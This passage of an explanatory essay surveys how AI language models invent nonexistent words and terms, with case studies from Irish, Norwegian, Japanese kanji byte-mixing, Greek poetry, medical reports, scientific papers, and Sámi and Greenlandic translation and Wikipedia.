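Castilho and colleagues ask whether people might start using words like these if they read them often enough. They leave the question open and have no evidence that anyone has adopted one. But Irish has changed in this way before, without machines being involved. A 1959 English–Irish dictionary translates "zoo" as *gairdín ainmhithe*, or "garden of animals". The Irish–English dictionary of 1977 has *zú*, a respelling of the English word, and no longer lists the older phrase.

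The example doesn't show that speakers stopped saying *gairdín ainmhithe*, because an Irish–English dictionary is arranged by Irish words and may leave out a phrase whose meaning is obvious from its parts. It does show that respelling an English word, as the models did with *blaide*, can produce a word that dictionaries accept, such as *zú*, which might have looked like a mistake in 1959.

Tearma.ie, Ireland's national database of official terms, is the nearest thing Irish has to a package registry. Before adding *micririaltóir*, its maintainers would have to notice the word, decide whether it's well formed and check that it means the right thing. They might well prefer a version with *rialtán*. A listing would encourage translators and teachers to use the word, but it wouldn't make anyone say it, and speakers can adopt a word that no official body has approved. A package name, by contrast,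 becomes real as soon as one person registers it.

An invented word is most likely to catch on when Irish has no word for the thing it names. Speakers would adopt *blaide* only if they preferred it to *lanna*, which they already have. Some linguists think such replacements harm Irish, while other people welcome imperfect Irish as a step towards speaking it well. In the preprint of the Irish study, Castilho and colleagues quote a commentator who says that "broken Irish is better than smart English". This argument is stronger for learners, who can improve with practice, than for published translations, whose mistakes remain and may spread.

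Learners may be the most likely to pick up invented words because they are less able to recognise them as invented. RTÉ's *Ní thuigim*, an article by researchers behind *Irish-BLiMP*, says roughly one million people are actively learning Irish. It warns that public bodies could spread flawed Irish if they use AI without testing it. Many of the invented words also resemble learners' own mistakes, so their origin would be hard to trace. If *blaide* began to appear in students' essays, some students might have got it from ChatGPT and others might have made it up themselves.

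Machine-written text can also reach readers through trusted sources. In *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*, the National Library of Wales describes using a detailed series of prompts to have ChatGPT summarise English Wikipedia articles in 100 to 150 words of Welsh, on topics that had no Welsh article. An invented word in such an article would be more likely to spread than one in a private chat, because people use Wikipedia to learn what things are called and companies train new models on it.

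However, a word can spread only if people come across the same form repeatedly. The models in these experiments often translated the same word differently from each other, and even a single model was often inconsistent. The two ChatGPT models used different words for "benchmarks", and the smaller one translated "evolution" as both *evoláid* and *evólúisian*. The five invented words for "tractor" all came from one model. Most of these forms would probably disappear for lack of use, but a model can also use an invented word consistently, as with *gaothchumhachta*, which appears nine times in one article.

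An official term can exist before a model has learned it. The correct Irish for "nacelle" is *naoisil*, and Castilho and colleagues suggest that terminologists may have introduced it after GPT-4o's training. If so, the model could not have known the word unless someone gave it access to the database.

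## Invented words in Norwegian, Japanese and English

Irish has little text online, and this shortage of training data could explain most of the words that models invent in Irish. If it were the whole explanation, models should almost never invent words in languages with plenty of text. Norwegian has far more text than Irish, Japanese far more than Norwegian, and English the most. Models have produced nonexistent words or terms in all three, but apparently much less often than in Irish. In the best-known English cases, the models may have copied a human or scanning error rather than invented a word.

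### A machine-written dictionary

The company Nomedia Norge runs ordlista.no, a website advertised as a complete resource for the Norwegian language. Freely available AI models write its articles. The newspaper Aftenposten reported that Bjørn Wilhelmsen, a school principal, found the site by searching Google for the Norwegian word for "messy". The site's article on the word gave wrong comparative forms, roughly like "messierer" and "messiestest" in English. It also gave a meaningless string of letters as a synonym for "mess".

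Wilhelmsen blocked the site on the school's network and reported it to the Norwegian Language Council, the state body responsible for official spelling. Several other teachers and principals contacted the Council. It found made-up words, bad grammar and expressions that don't exist in Norwegian.

Some of the errors were false statements about real words. For example, the site presented the ordinary words for "cuddle" and "nonsense" as dialect words. It also described the dialects of one region as close to pure Bokmål, the more common of the two written standards of Norwegian, although every municipality there uses the other standard, Nynorsk. Checking that each word exists would not catch these errors.

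The case doesn't show how often models invent Norwegian words, because nobody counted the errors or identified the models, and people who complain about a website tend to quote its worst passages. The bigger worry is that the words appeared in a dictionary. Norwegian has something closer to a registry than most languages do, since Ordbøkene, the website of the two standard dictionaries, is the authority on spelling in both written standards. But a learner checking a word may well use a search engine, as Wilhelmsen did, and end up at the machine-written dictionary instead.

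Åse Wetås, the Council's director, said that readers need to already know some Norwegian to notice how bad the site is. The Council can refuse to approve the site for schools and can warn people about it, but it can do little else.

### Four chatbots writing Norwegian

The Council (Språkrådet) has also tested ordinary chatbots. *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025) covers 68,635 words that four chatbots wrote in April and May 2025. The prompts asked for articles and short stories in correct Bokmål or Nynorsk, such as a long story about a boy felling trees with his father and uncle. Six experienced proofreaders marked the errors, then two of them reviewed every text again. The table gives errors per 100 words.

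| Chatbot | Bokmål | Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 1.48 | 2.61 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.28 | 2.35 |
| Le Chat | 2.23 | 3.36 |
| NorMistral | 1.35 | 2.27 |

These figures cover everything from misplaced commas to faulty logic, with no separate count of invented words. The proofreaders would most likely have counted an invented form as a grammatical error, a category that includes spelling and inflection. Copilot made only about eight such errors in 9,480 words of Bokmål, so it can't have invented many words unless the proofreaders counted some as unidiomatic phrasing.

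Unnatural expressions are easier to find. Copilot wrote *ho tok eit djupt pust*, a word-for-word translation of "she took a deep breath". Each word is Norwegian, but the phrase is not idiomatic. The proofreaders counted 40 borrowings from English across the four chatbots, 35 of them translated phrases like this one. They left out many others they considered less serious.

All four chatbots made more errors in Nynorsk, which has fewer writers and therefore less text to learn from. Part of the gap may instead be because Nynorsk allows many alternative forms, and the proofreaders counted switching between them within a text as an error.

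NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model from the University of Oslo, did about as well overall as ChatGPT and Copilot. Its developers took a multilingual model and trained it further on Norwegian text. The results suggest that more training text in a language can make up for a smaller model, at least for spelling and inflection. But NorMistral made more errors of logic and phrasing than Copilot in both written standards of Norwegian.

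### Half of one character and half of another

In Japanese, a model can make a mistake within a single character. Computers store each kanji, a character Japanese borrowed from Chinese, as three or more bytes. If a kanji is in the model's vocabulary, the model can write it as one token. Otherwise it has to build the character from tokens of one or two bytes, and it may combine the first bytes of one character with the last bytes of another.

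Iwamoto and Kanayama (2024), in *LLM Neologism*, call the result a "neo-word". They argue that neo-words appear when two common words start with the same character and are used in similar contexts. One such pair, 勤務 ("work") and 勤怠 ("work attendance"), produced 勤勠, which isn't a word. The table shows the bytes of each second character in hexadecimal.

| Second character | First byte | Second byte | Third byte |
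|---|---|---|---|
| 務, as in 勤務 ("work") | E5 | 8B | 99 |
| 怠, as in 勤怠 ("work attendance") | E6 | 80 | A0 |
| 勠, in the invented 勤勠 | E5 | 8B | A0 |

The model begins to write 務 and gets the first two bytes right. The last byte should be 99, but A0 is also likely because it ends the other word. If the model picks A0, it writes a character that belongs to neither word. The package name `react-codeshift` is also a mixture, but unlike single bytes, its parts mean something to a reader.

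The character 勠 is a real but rare kanji meaning "join forces", and it is included in Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. Unicode has about 100,000 kanji, most of which few people ever use, so a wrong combination of bytes can easily produce a real one. A program that checked each character against Unicode would accept 勠, just as a lookup on PyPI accepts the wrong package name `skimage`.

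To find out how often this happens, Iwamoto and Kanayama listed pairs of words that a model might mix up and picked Wikipedia titles containing one of those words. They asked models to describe each title in Japanese in as much detail as possible, and collected 3,187 responses. They report one neo-word, a mixture of the words for "acoustics" and "sound range". It came from Elyza, a Japanese version of Meta's Llama 2.

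Iwamoto and Kanayama found other neo-words by searching the web, including some in Chinese and Korean. On one Japanese page, a sentence about explaining something to foreign tourists contained a mixture of the words for "clear" and "obvious". Many of the pages seemed to be machine-written, and some had "AI" in the site's title. The researchers worked out which model was responsible from how its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would divide the two source words.

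| Model | Kanji in vocabulary | Neo-word found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 549 | Yes, on the web |
| Llama 2 | 701 | Yes, on the web |
| Elyza | 701 | Yes, in the test |
| Swallow | 2,835 | No |
| Granite | 5,663 | No |
| Elyza-fast | 7,235 | No |

Japan's official list of kanji for everyday use has 2,136 characters, so the first three models had to build at least two-thirds of them from pieces. The share was even higher for Korean in GPT-3.5, whose vocabulary contained 129 of the 11,172 possible syllable characters.

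Iwamoto and Kanayama conclude that a larger vocabulary helps to avoid neo-words. They are very likely right, because a model that writes a character as one token can't stop halfway through it. Their test adds little support, since neo-words are rare. If Elyza's true rate was one per 3,187 responses, a model with the same rate would produce none in more than a third of such tests. The search also excluded mixtures that formed an everyday character, so it missed some errors.

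A larger Japanese vocabulary in a multilingual model leaves less room for other languages. Nobody seems to have repeated the count with tokenizers released since 2024. A model whose vocabulary covers the everyday kanji should make this error mainly with rare characters, such as those in some personal names.

### Invention under pressure

Models invent more words when a task leaves them few real ones. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), models wrote rhyming poems in Greek while a separate program checked whether the lines rhymed. When no ordinary word fitted, the more capable models sometimes made one up. Claude 4.5 often invented words, most of them with a plausible meaning. One was θάρραμα, which seems to combine θάρρος ("courage") and χάραμα ("dawn"). GPT-4o invented few words, and almost none were nonsense.

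The stronger model invented more words here, whereas the weaker one did in the Irish translations, perhaps because the stronger model tried harder to pass the rhyme checker. θάρραμα may not be an error in a poem, since poets coin words too, but it would be one in a translated manual.

The prompt has a similar effect in Korean. *KoAGE* reports that groups of models left to talk among themselves coined new words in 8–24% of sessions. To get more, the researchers gave the models personalities and a social setting and reminded them how Korean forms words. These coinages were deliberate, so they don't show how often a model invents a Korean word by accident, but the 8–24% rate suggests that models seldom coin words in ordinary conversation.

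### "Basilar ganglia"

*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) includes a report that Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical models, wrote from a head CT scan. One of the report's findings is an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died because its blood supply was cut off, but no part of the brain is called the "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia are brain structures that help control movement, and the basilar artery carries blood to the brainstem.

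Google had presented this report as a success because the infarct was real and the radiologist's report had missed it. The neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the wrong term and told Google. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Google then changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the correction. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The paper, which has more than 50 authors, still contained the error when The Verge published its article.

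*Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) explains "basilar" in a caption as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data. If so, Med-Gemini repeated a human mistake, as GPT-2 may have done with words like "teached". The explanation is plausible because many radiologists dictate their reports, and the two words sound alike. But the caption doesn't include a count of the mistake in the training data.

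Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. The two explanations are compatible. A few reports containing the error could have made "basilar ganglia" possible, and the many correct mentions of the basilar artery could have made "basilar" even more likely.

Doctors also disagree about how much the error matters. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, called it "super dangerous", and doctors do treat problems in the basal ganglia and the basilar artery very differently. In this report, however, "left" and "ganglia" both point to the basal ganglia, since the basilar artery is a single vessel along the midline. A specialist would probably understand what the model meant.

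False findings written in correct medical English are a bigger danger than invented terms, because a doctor might notice "basilar ganglia" but would see nothing odd about the word "cyst". A radiologist compared 92 of Med-Gemini's reports on head and neck scans with the original reports, and judged only 17% to be at least as good. Among the reports with the most serious errors, about half missed something and the other half described things that weren't there, such as cysts or bleeding.

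### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way of making detailed images with a beam of electrons. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, although each of its words is in the dictionary. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a scientific paper and posted a comment about it in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) reports that it was in 22 papers by April 2025.

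They trace the phrase to two unrelated errors. The first happened when someone digitised articles from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" is in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software ignored the gap between the columns and joined the words into one phrase. The second error was in translation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019.

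Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original articles to continue. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently wrote the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3.5's 17 most likely continuations all contained it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. The researchers think the models learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

This is good evidence that the models had learned the phrase from faulty text. But the prompts came from the articles where the phrase arose, so the results don't show that the models would use it when asked an ordinary question about microscopes. They also don't show that models put the phrase into the 22 papers. The first two came out before GPT-3, and most of the papers that the fraud investigator Alexander Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which fits the translation error.

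Magazinov suspects that a model produced text containing the phrase, and that a network of fraudulent authors then copied it. Both routes could have contributed to the increase in the 2020s. Either way, copying would have spread the phrase, much as it spread `react-codeshift` through GitHub.

The publisher Elsevier at first defended one of the papers, and a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor considered the phrase short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, and Magazinov mocked the idea that this is a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction. The editor could propose a meaning for a meaningless phrase, but doing the same for `df.write_csv` would not make it run in pandas.

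Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and suggest that it may be permanently embedded in AI systems. That seems too pessimistic, because many articles since 2025 have explained that the phrase is nonsense, and newer models have probably trained on some of them. A filter that removed every text containing the phrase would also remove these explanations. A program that screens scientific papers for signs of fraud now flags the phrase, but such a program can only catch phrases that someone has already noticed.

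### How often models invent English words

Nobody seems to have measured how often current models invent words in ordinary English. The closest figures are McCoy and colleagues' for GPT-2, which work out at about one malformed new word per 12,500 words, compared with about one per 50,000 in the human text.

In Castilho and colleagues' study of Irish translation, GPT-4o produced six malformed words, probably about 1.4 per 1,000 words of source text. That is about 17 times GPT-2's rate in English, although GPT-4o is a far better model. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 generated text freely while GPT-4o had to translate difficult technical texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that plentiful training text prevents most malformed words.

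Well-formed inventions are harder to count. A dictionary lookup would flag acceptable coinages like "IKEA-ness" along with surnames, product names and spelling mistakes, so a person would have to judge each flagged word. If current models still make malformed words at GPT-2's rate, a researcher would need about 125,000 words of output to find ten, and probably much more if they make fewer.

A model that rarely misforms an English word can still fail to recognise that a technical term is fake. *PhantomBench* tested 23 models on more than 60,000 fake terms and names. In some cases, the models treated them as real 86.7% of the time on average. Even the best models often did so, especially when the question assumed that the term existed. The models were given these fake terms, so the rates don't show how often models invent terms themselves.

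## Sámi and Greenlandic, where there is little text to learn from

Models learn from an enormous amount of English text and seldom invent English words. Most languages have far less text, and some have almost none. The Sámi people of northern Europe speak nine related languages, which are distant relatives of Finnish. The largest, North Sámi, has 20,000 to 26,000 speakers, and South Sámi has about 500. Greenlandic belongs to a different family and has roughly 60,000 speakers.

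The evidence on these languages is thin, and much of it comes from translation programs and older chatbots. But it suggests that machine-written text can become a large share of what later models learn from, a problem that is much smaller in English.

### Two million words

In *The Ethical Question*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) compare how much text the Nordic countries have collected in each of their languages. The researchers build language tools at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, and one of them is a native speaker of South Sámi.

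| Language | Million words collected | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Swedish | 14,400 | 1,440 |
| Finnish | 14,100 | 2,350 |
| North Sámi | 35 | 1,750 |
| Inari Sámi | 3.16 | 10,533 |
| South Sámi | 2 | 4,000 |

Norwegian and South Sámi have the same number of words of text per speaker, but South Sámi has so few speakers that Norwegian has 10,000 times as much text in total. Even if South Sámi speakers had published as much per person as Inari Sámi speakers, the collection would contain only about 5 million words.

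Wiechetek and colleagues knew of no usable language model built from less text than the Icelandic collection, which has 2.7 billion words. To write that much South Sámi in ten years, 500 people would each have to write about 1,500 words a day. A model that has already learned other languages may need less, but 2 million words is less than a thousandth of 2.7 billion.

The text also contains many errors. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a 2014 survey that found spelling errors in 9.02% of South Sámi words, compared with 5.2% in Lule Sámi and 0.65% in Icelandic. At 20 words per sentence, that is nearly two errors per sentence in South Sámi and about one every eight sentences in Icelandic.

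The 9.02% error rate may be too high for the collection as a whole. An automatic check found nonexistent word forms in only 13.4% of its South Sámi sentences. These average about seven words, so an error rate of 9% would put a mistake in nearly half of them. The check misses misspellings that form another word, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The survey was part of work on testing spellcheckers, and its texts may have had more errors than usual. Even 13.4% is far higher than the rate in English, where Wiechetek and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of sentences contain such errors.

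South Sámi has had an official spelling only since 1978. Most of the writers in the collection learned the language at school, for a few hours a week. People also carry over spelling habits from the majority languages, so those in Sweden may write ä where the standard has æ, and those in Norway may write ø where it has ö.

Misspelled names stop code from running, so published code has fewer misspellings than published text, where they can go uncorrected. The South Sámi text a model learns from may therefore contain a wrong form about as often as the right one, with nothing to show which is correct.

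### One sentence in South Sámi

In October 2023, Wiechetek and colleagues translated a Guardian article into South Sámi with Neurotõlge, a translation system from the University of Tartu in Estonia. Neurotõlge is a dedicated translator rather than a chatbot, and its developers trained it on far less text than Icelandic has. The article's first sentence is about hundreds of campaigners who had blocked a main road in Oslo. They wanted the demolition of two wind farms that Norway's government had described as violating human rights.

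The researchers marked 12 of the translation's 20 words as wrong. The table lists these 12 in order, along with *reerenasse*, which they left unmarked in the sentence but corrected in their list of errors.

| Word in the translation | Meaning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| *aalkoealmetji* | "Indigenous people's" | Grammar: wrong case |
| *byjresekampanjh* | "environmental campaigns" | Wrong word: should mean "campaigners" |
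| *aktem* | "one" | Grammar: a numeral used like the English "a" |
| *åejviehaerniem* | "main" plus something meaningless | Nonexistent: should be *åejviegæjnoem*, "main road" |
| *Oslosne* | "in Oslo" | Nonstandard form of *Oslovisnjie* |
| *biegkemeurhkedh* | none | Nonexistent: should be *dahpeme*, "closed" |
| *rïjvestidh* | "tear" | Grammar: should follow its object |
| *bïegkefaamoeh* | "wind power" | Wrong word: should mean "wind farms" |
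| *mejtie* | "which" | Grammar: wrong case and number |
| *reerenasse* | "government" | Grammar: wrong case |
| *gohtjeme* | "called" | Grammar: active instead of passive |
| *almetjereaktide* | "to human rights" | Marked as wrong, with no explanation |
| *mïedtelidh* | "to offend" | Marked as wrong, with no explanation |

The seven words they accepted include those for "and", "two" and "Norwegian". The verb "demand" is missing altogether.

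Only two of the words are certainly invented. The first, *åejviehaerniem*, starts with a real element meaning "main" and has the same final -m as the correct word, so it looks like a normal South Sámi noun. The second, *biegkemeurhkedh*, seems to contain the word for "wind", perhaps because the sentence later mentions wind farms. It also appears to have an infinitive ending ("to close") where the sentence needs a participle ("closed").

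Wiechetek and colleagues are most worried about the last part of the sentence. They say it means the opposite of the original, because the government seems to be accusing others of violating human rights. The translation no longer makes clear that the wind farms are the violation, but "opposite" is a little strong, since the government does the describing in the English sentence too. The errors they explain in this part are all real words in the wrong form.

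The system reversed the meaning more clearly in the article's next paragraph, where it used a verb meaning "embrace" although the original meaning was negative. Wiechetek and colleagues conclude that a South Sámi speaker could tell roughly what the article was about and where the events took place, but not what had happened. They chose the article to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the system makes such mistakes.

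### Reading North Sámi and writing it

Translating out of a small language seems to be much easier than translating into it. In *A Manual Evaluation Method of Neural MT for Indigenous Languages*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and Kummervold (2023) tested one system in each direction.

To translate North Sámi into Norwegian, the researchers further trained an existing multilingual model on 3,800 pairs of sentences. The model's listed training languages did not include North Sámi. A professional translator who speaks both languages natively then scored 34 sentences and fragments from 1 to 7 for how well the Norwegian read and how well it kept the meaning. The model averaged 5.8 for readability and 5.5 for meaning, while human translations of the same material scored 6 and 5.6.

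The scores are surprisingly high for so little training, but one judge and 34 items can't establish that the system equals a human translator. Some of the flow score comes from the model's knowledge of Norwegian, which has billions of words of text. Good flow can also hide missing content. One original sentence said that the issue of publicity and its relation to normal legal procedure were central. The model wrote only that "this" was a core point, and the translator gave it 6 for flow and 2 for content.

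They used the Tartu system again to translate three texts from English into North Sámi: the opening chapters of *Alice in Wonderland*, and news stories from the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CTV. They had no expert free to score the translations, so they ran them through spelling and grammar checkers built from hand-written rules. Between 4% and 5% of the words in the translations were non-words, compared with 1.8% in SIKOR, the main collection of Sámi text.

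Many of these non-words are ordinary misspellings. The system wrote *teleskopa* for *teleskohpa* ("telescope") and confused a with á, as people do. Others are harder to explain as misspellings, such as "Rabihtta-Hole" for "Rabbit-Hole", although North Sámi has the word *njoammilbiedju*. The system respelled "Rabbit", as happened with English words in the Irish translations, and left "Hole" in English.

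The checkers found few grammatical errors, but they can't detect every kind. A small manual check of *Alice* found wrong cases, missing agreement and many real words with the wrong meaning. When Alice falls down the hole, she asks whether the fall will never end, but in the translation she asks whether autumn will be finished yesterday. In a news story, a minister apologised to reindeer herders for permits to build wind farms. In the translation, the minister accused the herders, and the permits were for building wild reindeer.

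Translations can also leave out real forms, which a spellchecker can't detect. North Sámi, unlike English, has special forms for exactly two people, such as "the two of us". The translated texts contained hardly any, but speakers don't use these forms very often either, so four short texts are weak evidence.

### ChatGPT as a proofreader

Proofreading might seem to require fewer new words than translation, because a person has already written the sentence. In *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025) gave ChatGPT 101 North Sámi sentences, some correct and some with one or more errors, and asked it in English to correct the grammar. They compared it with GramDivvun, a checker based on hand-written rules and word lists.

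| System | Corrections that were right | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GramDivvun | 58% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 13% |

ChatGPT made about five wrong changes for every right one. Pirinen and Wiechetek describe non-words as a common mistake in its corrections. In one sentence, the writer had left the space out of *dáinna lágiin* ("in this way"), making it *dáinnalágiin*. Instead of adding the space, ChatGPT replaced the word with *dáidnalaččat*, which doesn't exist.

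ChatGPT also replaced real words with other real words. It changed *mánusiid* to *mánáid*, which turned a sentence about consultants working on manuscripts into one about children. Some of its explanations didn't match its corrections, including one that said *heivehit* should be *heivehit*.

GramDivvun also made mistakes. It didn't recognise the name Hijiri and changed it to Hiiri. A checker that relies on a list of known words will sometimes reject a real word, which is the opposite of inventing one. GramDivvun's developers can fix this by adding the name to the list, whereas nobody can correct a single word in ChatGPT so directly.

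The comparison probably favours GramDivvun. Pirinen and Wiechetek work at Divvun, the group that develops it, and they picked many of the sentences for kinds of error that are common in Sámi writing, which its developers would naturally have written rules for. The scoring was also strict, since a correction counted only if it changed exactly the right letters to exactly the right form. Pirinen and Wiechetek don't name the version of ChatGPT, and they note that the system had changed drastically by the time they prepared the final paper. The result is therefore a poor guide to current models, although the gap was very large.

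### The closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic has 60,000 speakers but still lacks people to check what appears online in the language. The Wikimedia Language Committee, which oversees the language editions of Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition on September 12, 2025. According to its decision, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible.

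People had filled the site with the output of experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later of AI tools such as Google Translate. The committee wrote that this had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete such pages. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, also reports that much of the edition came from people who didn't speak Greenlandic and used translation tools that produced grammatical errors and meaningless words.

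Neither account gives a count of the invented words or separates them from bad grammar. Machine translation was only one of the committee's reasons for closing the edition. It also cited the lack of a community and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. A few good editors might have kept the site usable. The remaining pages went to Wikimedia's Incubator, where volunteers develop new language editions, so someone could restart the project.

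Small Wikipedia editions often have no native speakers writing for them. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Trond Trosterud, a co-author of their paper, who found that only 7 of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages of the far north had native speakers among their writers.

Greenland has a language authority, Oqaasileriffik, which sets the spelling and approves new words. It has 12 members and some student assistants. Wikipedia editors don't need its approval to publish a word, and a person with a translation program can produce articles much faster than a few experts can read them.

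English Wikipedia has banned writing articles with language models since March 2026, but it makes an exception for machine translation from other editions. This exception is reasonable where thousands of fluent readers can correct the translations, but in Greenlandic, unchecked translation was the main problem.

### How bad pages return as training data

Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, and for a small language it may be one of the few large ones. When someone publishes a nonsensical machine translation there, a program collecting web pages can store it as a sample of the language, and a developer can train the next model on it. That model may repeat the nonsense words in new text, which people then publish. Closing a Wikipedia edition doesn't remove its pages from copies that developers have already made.

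The effect of machine-translated text depends heavily on the size of the language. If people published a million words of machine translation in each language, it would make up 0.005% of all Norwegian text but a third of all South Sámi text.

A rough calculation for North Sámi suggests that one round of this would do limited damage, at least to spelling. If a third of the text were machine translation with 5% non-words, and the rest had SIKOR's 1.8%, the overall rate would rise to about 2.9%. Even the 5% rate for machine translation is lower than the 9.02% of words with spelling errors in the South Sámi writing in the 2014 survey.

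But a count of non-words doesn't distinguish misspelled words from invented ones, and it leaves out real words used with the wrong meaning. A reader who knows South Sámi can usually work out which word a writer misspelled, but nobody can do that with *biegkemeurhkedh*.

Researchers have measured errors in the existing text and in some machine translations, but they have not shown that training on machine-written pages has made a Sámi or Greenlandic model worse. Wiechetek and colleagues base that concern partly on a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and others, which found that models trained on generated text lose part of what they had learned. Wiechetek and colleagues argue that the problem must be worse in small languages, where generated text can form a larger share. This is likely, but it also depends on how well developers filter their data, which is difficult when nobody on the team can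 read the language.

The harm to speakers is also a prediction. Pirinen and Wiechetek point out that many North Sámi speakers are stronger in speech than in writing and rely on proofreading tools for confidence. These speakers may accept a word like *dáidnalaččat*, which an expert can reject, or may become less willing to write in Sámi. Nobody has tested whether learners pick up such words. A study could give one group a chatbot and another a rule-based checker, then compare what they write without help.

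Machine text would also add to the pressure that majority languages already put on Sámi. Nearly all Sámi speakers use a majority language every day, and even skilled translators copy its phrasing. In one South Sámi children's book, a character walks "with big steps", a word-for-word copy of the Norwegian phrase, although South Sámi has a single adverb for this, *voepsijeslaakan*.

### Tests of newer models

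Large models have improved in several languages with little text. Of these, the closest to Greenlandic is Inuktitut, a related language of northern Canada. *BYOL* (2026) found that GPT-5 translated between Inuktitut and English better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though dedicated translation models did better still.

The same study gave the three models a test of general knowledge. Their accuracy fell by over 50% when the questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Translating the Inuktitut questions into English before asking them raised accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5. Many of the errors evidently came from misreading the question rather than from missing knowledge. The results don't show how many nonexistent words the models use when they write Inuktitut.

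*M-GATE* (2026) tested more recent models on translation in many languages. The table shows scores on its harder material, where higher is better.

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 High | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Guarani | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
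| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The biggest gains are mostly in the languages where the older models were weakest. Claude's score in Fijian rose by almost two-thirds. Its Maltese was already good and changed little, while its Kinyarwanda barely improved. The comparison doesn't include Sámi or Greenlandic, and most of the languages in it have far more speakers than either, so Claude may not have improved as much in South Sámi.

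North Sámi at least has a large grammar test. *Family Matters* (2025) used 2,536 pairs of sentences to see whether small models can learn the language when they are also trained on related languages (Finnish and Estonian) or on the majority languages around it (Norwegian and Swedish). Like the Irish test in which models chose between two sentences, this one doesn't count invented words.

Counting those requires people who know the language, but developers may be tempted to use another model instead. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared human and model judgments for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Three native speakers scored 100 machine-written texts from 1 to 5, and language models scored the output of the same systems.

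The native speakers saw much bigger differences between the systems than the model judges did. Their average scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the model judges' ranged from 1.89 to 2.89. For quality of language, the speakers gave YandexGPT-5-Lite 3.82 and a version of the much older GPT-2 only 2.33, but the model judges scored GPT-2 slightly higher. The speakers read only 11 texts from the Yandex model. Still, a model judge that fails to separate these two systems is unlikely to notice an invented word.

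Norway's government has asked the National Library to develop language models for the Sámi languages as well as for Bokmål and Nynorsk. The new models it released on August 10, 2026, were for Bokmål and Nynorsk, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* (2026). The government had paid Norwegian newspapers for the use of their articles. The main Sámi collection also depends on a newspaper, *Ávvir*, which donated all its issues since 1996. Many writers agreed to contribute only if developers used their texts to build language tools and did not publish them in full.

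## Whether models invent grammar

A child who says "goed" has made up a word but not a rule, since English does form past tenses with -ed. Many of the words models invent are like this. For example, Castilho and colleagues judged that 15 of GPT-4o's 21 invented Irish words followed the rules of Irish. Inventing grammar would mean making up the rule itself, which the table separates from two more ordinary kinds of error.

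| Kind of error | In code | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | leaving out a closing bracket | "the rivers was deep" |
| Applying a real rule where it doesn't hold | `write_csv` in pandas | "goed" |
| Following a rule that no speaker has | ending every loop with a made-up keyword | adding -ro to every plural |

Strange forms show that a model is following a rule of its own only if the same pattern recurs across many words. GPT-2's "tearingros" isn't evidence of such a rule, because its ending probably came from a Spanish word in the prompt.

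### Syntax errors in code

Models rarely break the rules of popular programming languages. In 2024, Tian and colleagues reported an average syntax error rate equivalent to one in 500 code samples.

Wrong names were a bigger problem. Tian and colleagues also built a benchmark from tasks on which several models had made the same type of error. On the tasks chosen for undefined variables and nonexistent properties, GPT-4 made such errors in 27.7% of samples. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier rate of one in 500, because the researchers picked tasks where these errors were frequent.

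The syntax figure may also be slightly too low. In one example, a model kept writing nearly identical functions until it reached its length limit, and Python reported a SyntaxError because the code stopped halfway. Tian and colleagues classed this as a failure of logic. If they left such cases out of the syntax count, more than one program in 500 had broken syntax.

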